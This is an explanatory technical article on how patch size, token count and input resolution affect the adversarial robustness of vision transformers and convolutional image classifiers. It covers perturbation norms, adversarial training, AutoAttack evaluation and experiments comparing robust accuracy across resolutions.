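# Patch size, token count and input resolution in adversarially robust vision transformers

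## How a vision transformer reads an image and how its robustness is measured

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector of numbers called a token, and exchanges information among the tokens to identify what the image shows. The design comes from language processing, where the tokens stand for words. Like other image classifiers, a vision transformer with ordinary training is easy to fool. Someone who knows the network can make it give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To make a network withstand these changes, researchers train it on altered images. A network is adversarially robust if its answers mostly stay the same under such changes.

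A vision transformer cuts a square input image into smaller squares. The input resolution, R, is the side length of the image in pixels. The patch size, P, is the side length of each smaller square, and the token count, N, is the number of these squares. Together, these three numbers determine how many pixel values an attacker can alter and how the model groups those values before any other processing.

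### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard vision transformer, which follows the language model it is based on as closely as possible. A square colour image with sides of R pixels is a grid of R × R × 3 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model cuts this grid into non-overlapping squares of P × P pixels and writes out the values of each square as one vector. For P = 16, each vector has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 entries.

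A learned matrix E then maps each of these vectors to a token of length D. This linear map is called the patch embedding, and it is the same for every patch. (Some robust models instead use a convolutional stem, a few small overlapping convolutions that shrink the image in steps.) D stays the same through all later layers. It is 768 in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-Base and 1,024 in their ViT-Large.

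Attention, the operation at the core of a transformer, takes no account of the order of its tokens, so the model has to add the information about where each patch sat. It does this with position embeddings, one learned vector for each place in the sequence, added to the token in that place. At the start of training these vectors hold nothing about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from the data which patches are neighbours. The standard model also puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch. The full input to the first layer is then

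$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^i$ is the vector of pixel values from patch i and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position embeddings.

The tokens then pass through two alternating kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each token computes a score against every token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents. In the other kind, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Information can therefore move between patches only through attention, but it can do so in the first attention layer, however far apart the patches are. After the last layer, a classification head computes a score for each class from the class token, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

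A model's name usually gives its size and patch size but not its input resolution. ViT-L/16 is the Large model with patches of 16×16 pixels, and ViT-S/16 is the Small model with the same patch size.

### Any two quantities fix the third

Along each side of the image the model fits R/P patches, so

$$N = (R/P)^2$$

Four cases show how the quantities trade against each other. The counts leave out the class token.

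| R | P | Grid of patches | N | Values per patch | Values in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 768 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 192 | 150,528 |
| 448 | 16 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 768 | 602,112 |
| 112 | 8 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 192 | 37,632 |

Halving the patch size or doubling the resolution from 224 to 448 pixels per side increases the token count from 196 to 784. Both changes have a similar effect on the attention layers and increase the compute needed to run the model, but doubling the resolution also gives an attacker four times as many values to alter.

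Any two of patch size, token count and input resolution determine the third, so an experiment can't change one while holding both others fixed. Suppose a model with 8-pixel patches is more robust than one with 16-pixel patches, both at 224 pixels. The smaller patches may be the reason, or the extra tokens may be. Keeping the token count at 196 while reducing the patch size from 16 to 8 pixels rules out the second explanation, but it requires shrinking the image to 112 pixels, which removes detail and leaves the attacker fewer pixel values to change.

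Resolution is easier to change after training than patch size. The shape of E depends on P, so a matrix trained on 16-pixel patches does not fit 8-pixel ones without some conversion. A larger image cut into patches of the old size can use the same E, but it produces a longer sequence, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate the position embeddings to fit the new grid. A higher R does not necessarily mean more detail. Enlarging a 112-pixel photograph to 224 pixels quadruples the number of values but adds no information about the scene.

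### What an attacker may change

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The definition has hardly moved since: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input, made from a real one by a small and well-crafted perturbation, that makes the model give the wrong output. "Small" needs a number, and researchers supply one by fixing a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image x that the model correctly assigns to class c. An altered image z is adversarial if

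$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $g_k(z)$ is the model's score for class k, and d is the number of values in the image. The last condition requires z to be a valid image, with every value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness).

The middle condition depends on how one measures the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation v:

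$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

If an attacker changes three values in an image by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02 and leaves the rest alone, the l1 norm of the change is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.05. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.03. The l-infinity norm, which the formula approaches as p grows, is the largest absolute change, 0.02. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they use these norms partly because earlier work did.

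Most of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the usual l-infinity budget is 4/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which makes 1/255 the smallest step. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets a stored value of 100 become anything from 96 to 104. The l-infinity norm limits each value separately, so every other value in the image can change by just as much at the same time. Under l2 and l1, all the changes share one total budget.

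That is why the budgets for the three norms differ so much. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, test with 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by 4/255 has an l2 norm of about 6.1 and an l1 norm of about 2,361, far above the l2 and l1 budgets. Conversely, an l1 budget of 75 lets the attacker move 75 values from 0 to 1, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Most values have less room to move, since one at 0.7 can rise by only 0.3. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, show that for an image of random values, the most damaging single step therefore changes somewhat more than 2ε values, which is more than 150 when ε = 75. Training against one of these norms does not guarantee resistance to another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

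One well-known family of attacks has no such limits. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen class, such as "toaster", wherever the sticker lies in the scene. The sticker replaces part of the image and is optimized over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, with no requirement that the change be hard to see. This adversarial patch is added by an attacker, whereas a transformer's patch is a cell of the grid into which the model cuts every image, and the two need not line up. With P = 16, a sticker of 48 × 48 pixels covers nine of the transformer's patches if its edges fall on the grid, and touches sixteen if they fall between the grid lines in both directions. Calling the sticker kind a "localized attack" reserves the word "patch" for the transformer's squares.

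### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images, the loss being a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training asks for a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

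$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is an attack that holds the weights θ fixed and looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L for image x with label y. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the loss were small at the true inner maximum for every image, no perturbation within the budget could cause a misclassification. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training approximates it.

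The cheapest takes a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

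$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For l-infinity, projection is clipping. With a budget of four brightness levels and steps of three, a stored value of 100 rises to 103 and then to 106, which is clipped to 104. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the third step lowers the value to 101, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

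PGD's performance depends heavily on the step size α. APGD, a variant from Croce and Hein's 2020 paper, sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, carries over some of the previous movement, and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved over a whole interval at an unchanged step size.

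The number of attack steps has to be small during training, since each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Singh and colleagues use two APGD steps per image, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. A model that withstands this fairly weak attack might still fail against one with more steps, so the evaluation has to use a much stronger attack than training did.

### The usual ImageNet test

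Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, explains that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so researchers report an upper bound. An attack that succeeds proves the model wrong on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A weak attack therefore overstates the model's robustness, even when the attacker knows all its weights, as RobustBench assumes.

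To make overestimates of robustness less likely, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) calls it the de facto standard. Two of the attacks are versions of APGD with 100 steps per run. One raises the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other tries in turn to push the image into each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, using a loss that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. That property matters because the gradient of the cross-entropy can vanish when a model is extremely confident, leaving a gradient attack with nothing to follow. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients,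 using 5,000 queries to the model. The attacks run one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four.

Testing on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes too much computation, so RobustBench fixed a random subset of 5,000. Singh and colleagues evaluate on that subset at 224 pixels. RobustBench keeps the l-infinity budget at 4/255 at every input resolution, on the grounds that this norm limits each value independently, though its creators acknowledge that the attacker's search space is not fully comparable across models. With 5,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points. A comparison between two models tested on the same images is somewhat more precise than that, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one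 is more robust.

Suppose a model classifies 3,500 of the 5,000 images correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 1,400 of those, leaving 2,100. Clean accuracy is 70% and robust accuracy is 42%. The 1,500 images the model misclassified before the attack count as failures in both figures. Dividing robust by clean accuracy gives the retained fraction, the share of correct answers that survive the attack, which is 60% here. A second model that classifies 3,000 images correctly and keeps 1,950 of them under attack has a higher retained fraction, 65%, but a lower robust accuracy, 39%. The two measures can also diverge when the resolution or patch size changes. If clean and robust accuracy rise in the same proportion, the model classifies more images correctly, but the attack still overturns the same share of its correct answers.

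## How image resolution changes what an attacker can do

Raising the input resolution R from 224 to 288 pixels increases the number of values an attacker can change, d = 3R², from 150,528 to 248,832. An l-infinity budget limits each value separately, so every added pixel gives the attacker three more values to change without reducing how much the others can change. This should make a model easier to attack at higher resolution, and in several experiments it does. But raising the resolution also changes the image the model receives, which can make attacks harder.

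### Every small perturbation has a larger copy

Suppose someone enlarges an image x by a whole-number factor b, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Enlarging a perturbation δ the same way leaves its l-infinity norm unchanged, because copying values doesn't change the largest one. Adding the enlarged perturbation to the enlarged image gives the same result as enlarging x + δ. An attacker at the higher resolution can therefore produce an enlarged copy of every perturbed image available at the lower one, plus many others, because the values inside a block can now differ. The factor from 224 to 288 is not a whole number, but bilinear interpolation behaves similarly. It makes each new value a weighted average of old ones, so the l-infinity norm of the enlarged perturbation never exceeds that of the original.

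Higher input resolution does not necessarily lower robust accuracy. A vision transformer cuts a larger image into more patches and may classify it differently from the small one, so a perturbation that fools the model at 224 pixels may fail when enlarged. If the model gave every enlarged image the same answer as the small one, each successful attack would carry over and robust accuracy would have to fall.

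In principle, higher resolution need not help the attacker. A classifier could average each b × b block of pixels and pass the resulting smaller image to a low-resolution classifier. If an attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε, each average also changes by at most ε, so the full classifier is at least as robust as the low-resolution one. This also holds for real photographs if the small version is the block average of the large one. The best achievable l-infinity robust accuracy therefore cannot fall when resolution rises by a whole factor, and the extra detail might raise it. Only experiments can show whether training finds such a classifier. Singh and colleagues measured small gains when they tested their models slightly above the training resolution.

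### Scaling l2 and l1 budgets

If an attacker changes each of d values by the same amount c, the perturbation has an l2 length of

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,c^2} = c\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \epsilon/\sqrt{d}$$

When the changes are unequal, ε/√d is their root mean square. A budget of 2 allows an average change of about 1.3/255 at 224 pixels but only 1.0/255 at 288, so a fixed l2 budget weakens as resolution rises. The copying argument also fails for an l2 budget, because enlarging a perturbation by a factor of b repeats each value b² times and multiplies the l2 length by b.

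Singh and colleagues compensate by raising the budget in proportion to √d, which is proportional to R for square images. A budget of 2.0 at 224 pixels becomes 2.57 at 288. They acknowledge that this may make the attack stronger, since a larger total also allows larger changes to individual values. A budget of 2.0 can change four values from 0 to 1, while 2.57 can change six. Those four and six values are almost the same share of their respective images, so it is hard to say which comparison is fairer.

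The general rule appears in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, where Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) set the budget for each norm to

$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

To keep the typical change per value constant, the l1 budget has to grow in proportion to d, the number of input values, so a budget of 75 at 224 pixels becomes 124 at 288.

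### What an extra value is worth

For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each input value's change times the gradient at that value. Under this approximation, the fast gradient sign step is the best l-infinity attack and raises the loss by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. An l2 attacker can raise it by ε times the l2 norm. A higher-resolution image has more values, which adds terms to both norms, but how the norms change also depends on whether the terms keep their size.

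In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how an attack's success depends on the number of values it can change at a fixed resolution. They attacked a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet images at 224 pixels, and allowed PGD to alter only a random subset of the values in each image. Under l-infinity, the success rate depended on ε multiplied by the share of values the attacker could change, so an attacker limited to half the values needed twice the ε for the same success rate. Under l2, it depended on ε times the square root of the share, so half the values required an ε about 1.4 times as large. Both results match the gradient formula. At a fixed ε, success dropped substantially only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the values.

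This does not directly apply to a change in resolution. Godfrey and colleagues kept the network and image size fixed, but a network built for larger images may respond less to each input value.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how the effect of a fixed l-infinity budget grows with the number of input values, d. Standard initialization gives a neuron's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady scale from layer to layer. A neuron connected to all d values then has weights of typical size 1/√d, and adding up the sizes of d such weights gives a gradient l1 norm that grows as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not let the weights shrink. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds at initialization for a broad class of deep fully connected and convolutional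 networks. By this rule, going from 224 to 288 pixels per side makes the same l-infinity budget about 29% more damaging. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Vision transformers have those as well as attention, so for them the 29% is at most a rough guide.

To test whether the growth persists after training, the same researchers enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks with equal parameter counts at each size, using PGD training of varying strength. With weak or no adversarial training, the gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability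 was essentially the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32 pixels.

On a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels, PGD training reached much better trade-offs with the original images than with downsampled versions. This is evidence that a robust model can use high-resolution detail, but the attacks were weak. They could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a twentieth of the usual 4/255.

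### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

Another argument is geometric and applies to any classifier. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a point in a d-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each value in the image. If a set fills at least half of this cube and d is large, almost every point of the cube lies within a short l2 distance of the set. When a classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class, the rest of the cube is such a set, so almost every point is close to a region that the classifier assigns to another class.

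To turn this into a statement about images, the theorem needs a limit on how densely a class packs its images into any part of the cube. Call the highest density U_c, which is 1 if the class spreads evenly over the whole cube and larger otherwise. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

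The exponent follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

With U_c = 1 and a budget of 2, the formula guarantees success on practically every image, but the guarantee is extremely sensitive to U_c. Suppose a class spreads evenly over a slightly smaller cube that leaves out one ten-thousandth of each value's range. At 224 pixels, these reductions multiply across 150,528 dimensions, which raises U_c to about 3.4 million and lowers the guarantee to roughly 4%. Photographs fill far less of the cube than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

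For l-infinity the formula is even weaker. At 4/255 it gives about 1 − 10 U_c, which is negative for every possible class. Shafahi and colleagues tighten the bound for classes that occupy a very small part of the cube, but the tighter bound also depends on U_c. They also found sets that nearly match the original bound, so it cannot be improved much in general.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubt that dimension is the main cause. They enlarged MNIST, a set of 28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, by copying pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the l2 budget grows by the same factor as the side length. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the images grew. But with adversarial training, the perturbations needed to fool a network were about twice as long at 56 pixels as at 28, and twice as long again at 112, which matches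 the scaling they had proved for the best possible classifier. They also compared 56-pixel MNIST with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of values per image. CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, which they attribute to its more varied images.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to it. If these images lie far from the boundary of the class's region, the fact that most other points lie near the boundary explains nothing about them.

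Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a classifier is robust to l2 perturbations of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is because robustly classified images lie at least ε inside their class's region, and trimming a high-dimensional region by ε on every side removes almost all its volume.

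Concentration alone does not guarantee robustness, since two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition: very little of each class may lie within 2ε of the sets where the other classes are concentrated. Under both conditions, a robust classifier exists, and one can build it by assigning each class its own set plus a margin of ε. This does not contradict the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees nothing when U_c is huge. But proving that a robust classifier exists does not generally show how to find it, and nobody knows whether natural image classes at 224 pixels are far enough apart.

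### The same photographs at four resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumptions and the outcome on real images. They first estimated how much space each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, aligned with their main directions of variation. At every size from 32 to 96 pixels, the box was an exponentially small part of the space, and the rate of shrinkage rose with resolution. For their seed photographs, the average exponent per dimension rose from 0.80 to 2.91. These estimates needed at least 30,000 images per class, but the researchers often had only a few hundred, so they produced the rest by altering the originals, for example by flipping, rotating and cropping them. The boxes may therefore understate the variety of the real classes. If the estimates are accurate, the classes meet the concentration condition of Pal and colleagues, and the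 guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for them. The researchers did not test separation between classes, which they consider generally intractable.

For the main experiment they used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

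They downsampled every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, and trained and tested each model at a single size. Three of the four backbones were convolutional networks: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50. The fourth was the image encoder of CLIP, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with text, followed by a small trainable classifier. They built one version of each backbone with no defence, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG compression of the input, and one with a denoising network in front. This gave 64 models per dataset and 192 across the three datasets.

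The researchers used an l2 version of PGD with up to 5,000 steps and effectively no limit on distortion. For each correctly classified image, they tuned the attack to find the smallest distortion that changed the model's prediction, measured as the mean squared change per value. They reported the distortion at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, this threshold for the most robust model at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. Most of the other models followed the same trend. One exception was MobileNet with JPEG compression on ResynthDB, whose threshold rose slightly between 64 and 128 pixels before falling steeply. Adversarial training produced the most robust model in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

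The interpretation of these numbers depends on how one measures the perturbation. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on VegSeed, the total l2 length is the square root of the product of d and the mean squared change.

| R | Values in the image | Mean squared change for 90% success | Root-mean-square change per value | Total l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0/255 | 1.72 |
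| 128 | 49,152 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6/255 | 2.22 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2/255 | 3.80 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7/255 | 4.55 |

At 400 pixels, the attacker needs less than half as much change per value as at 64 pixels, but about 2.6 times as much total l2 length. This network would therefore look more robust at 400 pixels with a fixed l2 budget, and less robust with a budget scaled by √d. The mean squared change fell 5.6-fold. It would have fallen 39-fold if the required l2 length had stayed constant, as the initialization result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests.

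The adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 behaved almost identically, and its l2 length also grew about 2.6 times. But on ResynthDB, the l2 length for the same kind of model shrank from 0.80 to 0.32, so the larger images were easier to attack by either measure. The same was true for the undefended ResNet-50. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a task relies on weak cues, and the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably weak cues.

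The training attack complicates the comparison because it used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If 0.01 is the l2 length of a step, as is usual for l2 attacks, the attack could move an image an l2 distance of at most 2, which is enough to reach the threshold at 64 pixels but not the one at 400. Some of the decline might then come from a training attack that was too short for the larger images. The threshold also leaves out clean accuracy. The high-resolution models generally classified more unaltered images correctly, and they could still have higher robust accuracy under very small perturbations.

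The researchers also tried to force particular wrong answers. On VegSeed, this took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400, averaged over target classes. They proved that the extra change needed should vanish in high dimensions, but the proof assumes a bounded U_c, which is doubtful given their own measurements. On ResynthDB, the ratio was no lower at 400 pixels than at 64.

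The study provides little evidence about vision transformers in particular. Its only transformer was the CLIP encoder, which received every image resized to 224 pixels, so the token count was the same at all four resolutions. The encoder's weights were also frozen, so adversarial training could adjust only the small classifier behind it. This may be why the model remained much easier to attack than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on VegSeed and Food-30.

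### Searching for a perturbation in a larger image

An attacker with access to the gradient does not directly need more steps to find a perturbation at higher resolution, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value at once, but each pass takes more compute. When Singh and colleagues varied the test resolution in their supplementary experiments, they saved compute by limiting the attack to 40 steps and three target classes on 1,000 images. A shortened attack can overstate robustness, and it isn't clear whether the error grows with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running 5,000 steps, but they did not report how many steps each resolution needed.

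Attackers who can only query the model have a harder time. Estimating the gradient one value at a time would take at least 150,528 queries for a single step at 224 pixels and 248,832 at 288. Square Attack avoids this by changing whole square blocks of pixels. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries at any resolution, and it remains uncertain how much more those queries achieve on a small image than on a large one.

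*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, but it counts an attack as effective only if it also escapes a detector. The detector checks the image's spatial frequencies for traces of the perturbation, and the attacks were not designed to evade it. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network every time at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, while the share of attacks that also escaped one version of the detector fell from 11% to 4% and then 0.7%. RobustBench's measure of robust accuracy does not take detection into account.

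The raw success rate can show an effect of resolution only when the budget is small enough for some attacks to fail. On a task of recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities, AutoAttack with a budget of 0.5/255 succeeded on 11% of images at 32 pixels, 28% at 64 and 62% at 128. The detector did little better than chance at this budget, and the share of attacks that both fooled the network and escaped detection rose from 6% to 33%. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network at each size, without adversarial training, so these figures show that ordinary networks become more vulnerable as resolution increases, but not how much of that increase adversarial training would remove.

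## Testing robust models at a higher resolution than they were trained on

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained a separate model for every image size, so both the network and the attacker's search space changed with image size. Singh and colleagues instead adversarially trained models on 224-pixel images and attacked them, without retraining, on test images of 192 to 384 pixels per side. Robust accuracy rose slightly with resolution and peaked at 256 or 288 pixels for every model, even though a larger image gives an l-infinity attacker more values to change.

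### Fitting a larger image into a trained transformer

The transformers in this experiment keep their patch size of 16 pixels, so the token count rises with resolution, from 196 at 224 pixels to 324 at 288 and 576 at 384. Singh and colleagues prepare a test image of R pixels by resizing the photograph to R/0.875 pixels and keeping the central R × R square. They use the same ratio at every resolution, so the crop always covers the same part of the scene, divided into more patches as the resolution rises.

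Most of a transformer's weights work with any number of tokens. The position embeddings don't, because training produced one vector for each place in a 14 × 14 grid, and a 256-pixel image has a 16 × 16 grid. Interpolation fills the gap by treating the learned vectors as a tiny 14 × 14 picture and enlarging it. In a row of n new patches, counted from zero, the centre of patch i falls at position

$$\frac{14\,(i + \tfrac12)}{n} - \tfrac12$$

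in the old row. For n = 16, the second patch falls at 0.81. Linear interpolation therefore gives it a mixture of 19% of the first old vector and 81% of the second. The class token has no place in the grid and keeps its own vector.

After interpolation, the middle of the image keeps the same position vector, but neighbouring patches are closer together in the original coordinates, 0.875 of a step apart at 256 pixels and 0.58 at 384. If an attention layer learned to find a neighbouring patch from the difference between two position embeddings, that difference is now smaller than any in training.

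### Small gains at the training budget

Singh and colleagues first compared resolutions using a shortened attack, then ran the full AutoAttack at the best resolution for each model. Besides vision transformers, they tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and Isotropic ConvNeXt. The latter cuts the image into 16-pixel patches like a vision transformer but mixes the tokens with convolutions instead of attention. Accuracies are percentages, and the l-infinity budget is 4/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

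| Model | Best R | Clean accuracy, 224 → best R | Robust accuracy, 224 → best R | Retained fraction, 224 → best R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 256 | 69.2 → 69.9 | 44.0 → 44.2 | 63.6 → 63.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 72.5 → 73.7 | 48.1 → 49.3 | 66.3 → 66.9 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 76.3 → 76.6 | 54.7 → 55.8 | 71.7 → 72.8 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 288 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 44.2 → 46.4 | 64.1 → 65.2 |
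| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 288 | 70.2 → 72.3 | 45.9 → 48.1 | 65.4 → 66.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 72.4 → 72.4 | 48.6 → 49.4 | 67.1 → 68.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 288 | 72.7 → 74.8 | 49.5 → 50.8 | 68.1 → 67.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 256 | 75.9 → 76.9 | 56.1 → 57.3 | 73.9 → 74.5 |

A gain of 1.2 points is a net gain of about 60 images out of 5,000. The plain ViT-S gained about eight images, which could easily be chance. Choosing the best of several resolutions also inflates the gain a little. Still, all eight models improved, and the large models that Singh and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs were also most robust at 256 pixels.

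In most of these models, higher clean accuracy accounts for more than half of the robust gain. If the ConvNeXt-B had still kept 73.9% of its correct answers under attack at 256 pixels, its extra point of clean accuracy would have added 0.7 of the 1.2 points it gained in robust accuracy. But the ViT-B's clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which would explain about 0.2 points of its 1.1-point robust gain, and the ConvNeXt-T without a convolutional stem became more robust with no gain in clean accuracy.

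This is only arithmetic, because the retained fraction at each resolution is computed over a different set of images. Images that a model classifies correctly only at the higher resolution are probably borderline and easy to attack. If so, a constant retained fraction means the images it already classified correctly at 224 pixels became somewhat harder to attack.

### Larger budgets reverse the gain

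Singh and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem only at a budget of 4/255, then ran AutoAttack on it at five resolutions and four budgets. The table gives robust accuracy, with the retained fraction in brackets, both in percent.

| Budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 (87.2) | 66.9 (88.1) | 67.9 (88.3) | 68.6 (88.3) | 68.4 (88.6) |
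| 4/255 | 53.0 (71.5) | 56.1 (73.9) | 57.3 (74.5) | 57.2 (73.6) | 56.6 (73.3) |
| 6/255 | 41.0 (55.3) | 43.8 (57.7) | 44.4 (57.7) | 44.5 (57.3) | 43.0 (55.7) |
| 8/255 | 29.5 (39.8) | 30.4 (40.1) | 31.0 (40.3) | 29.8 (38.4) | 27.9 (36.1) |

At 4/255, the model keeps about 74% of its correct answers under attack from 224 to 288 pixels, so robust accuracy rises roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. At 8/255, robust accuracy rises slightly at 256 pixels, then drops below its 224-pixel value. At 320 pixels, the model keeps only 36% of its correct answers, down from 40% at 224, even though it classifies more unaltered images correctly.

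Singh and colleagues conclude that at higher resolution, the attack strengthens with the budget faster than clean accuracy can compensate. The gradient approximation, in which the damage is ε times the gradient's l1 norm, suggests why. If that norm is somewhat larger at 320 pixels than at 224, the extra damage is four times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255. The benefit of a better image does not depend on the budget in this way. Between 224 and 320 pixels, robust accuracy changed by +1.5, +0.5, −0.8 and −2.5 points as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. The change falls almost steadily and crosses zero at about 5/255.

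The 192-pixel column shows the benefit of higher resolution most clearly. An attacker has about a quarter fewer values to change at 192 pixels than at 224, yet the model retains 71.5% at 4/255, compared with 73.9% at 224 pixels. Over that range, the smaller image hurts the model more than it limits the attacker.

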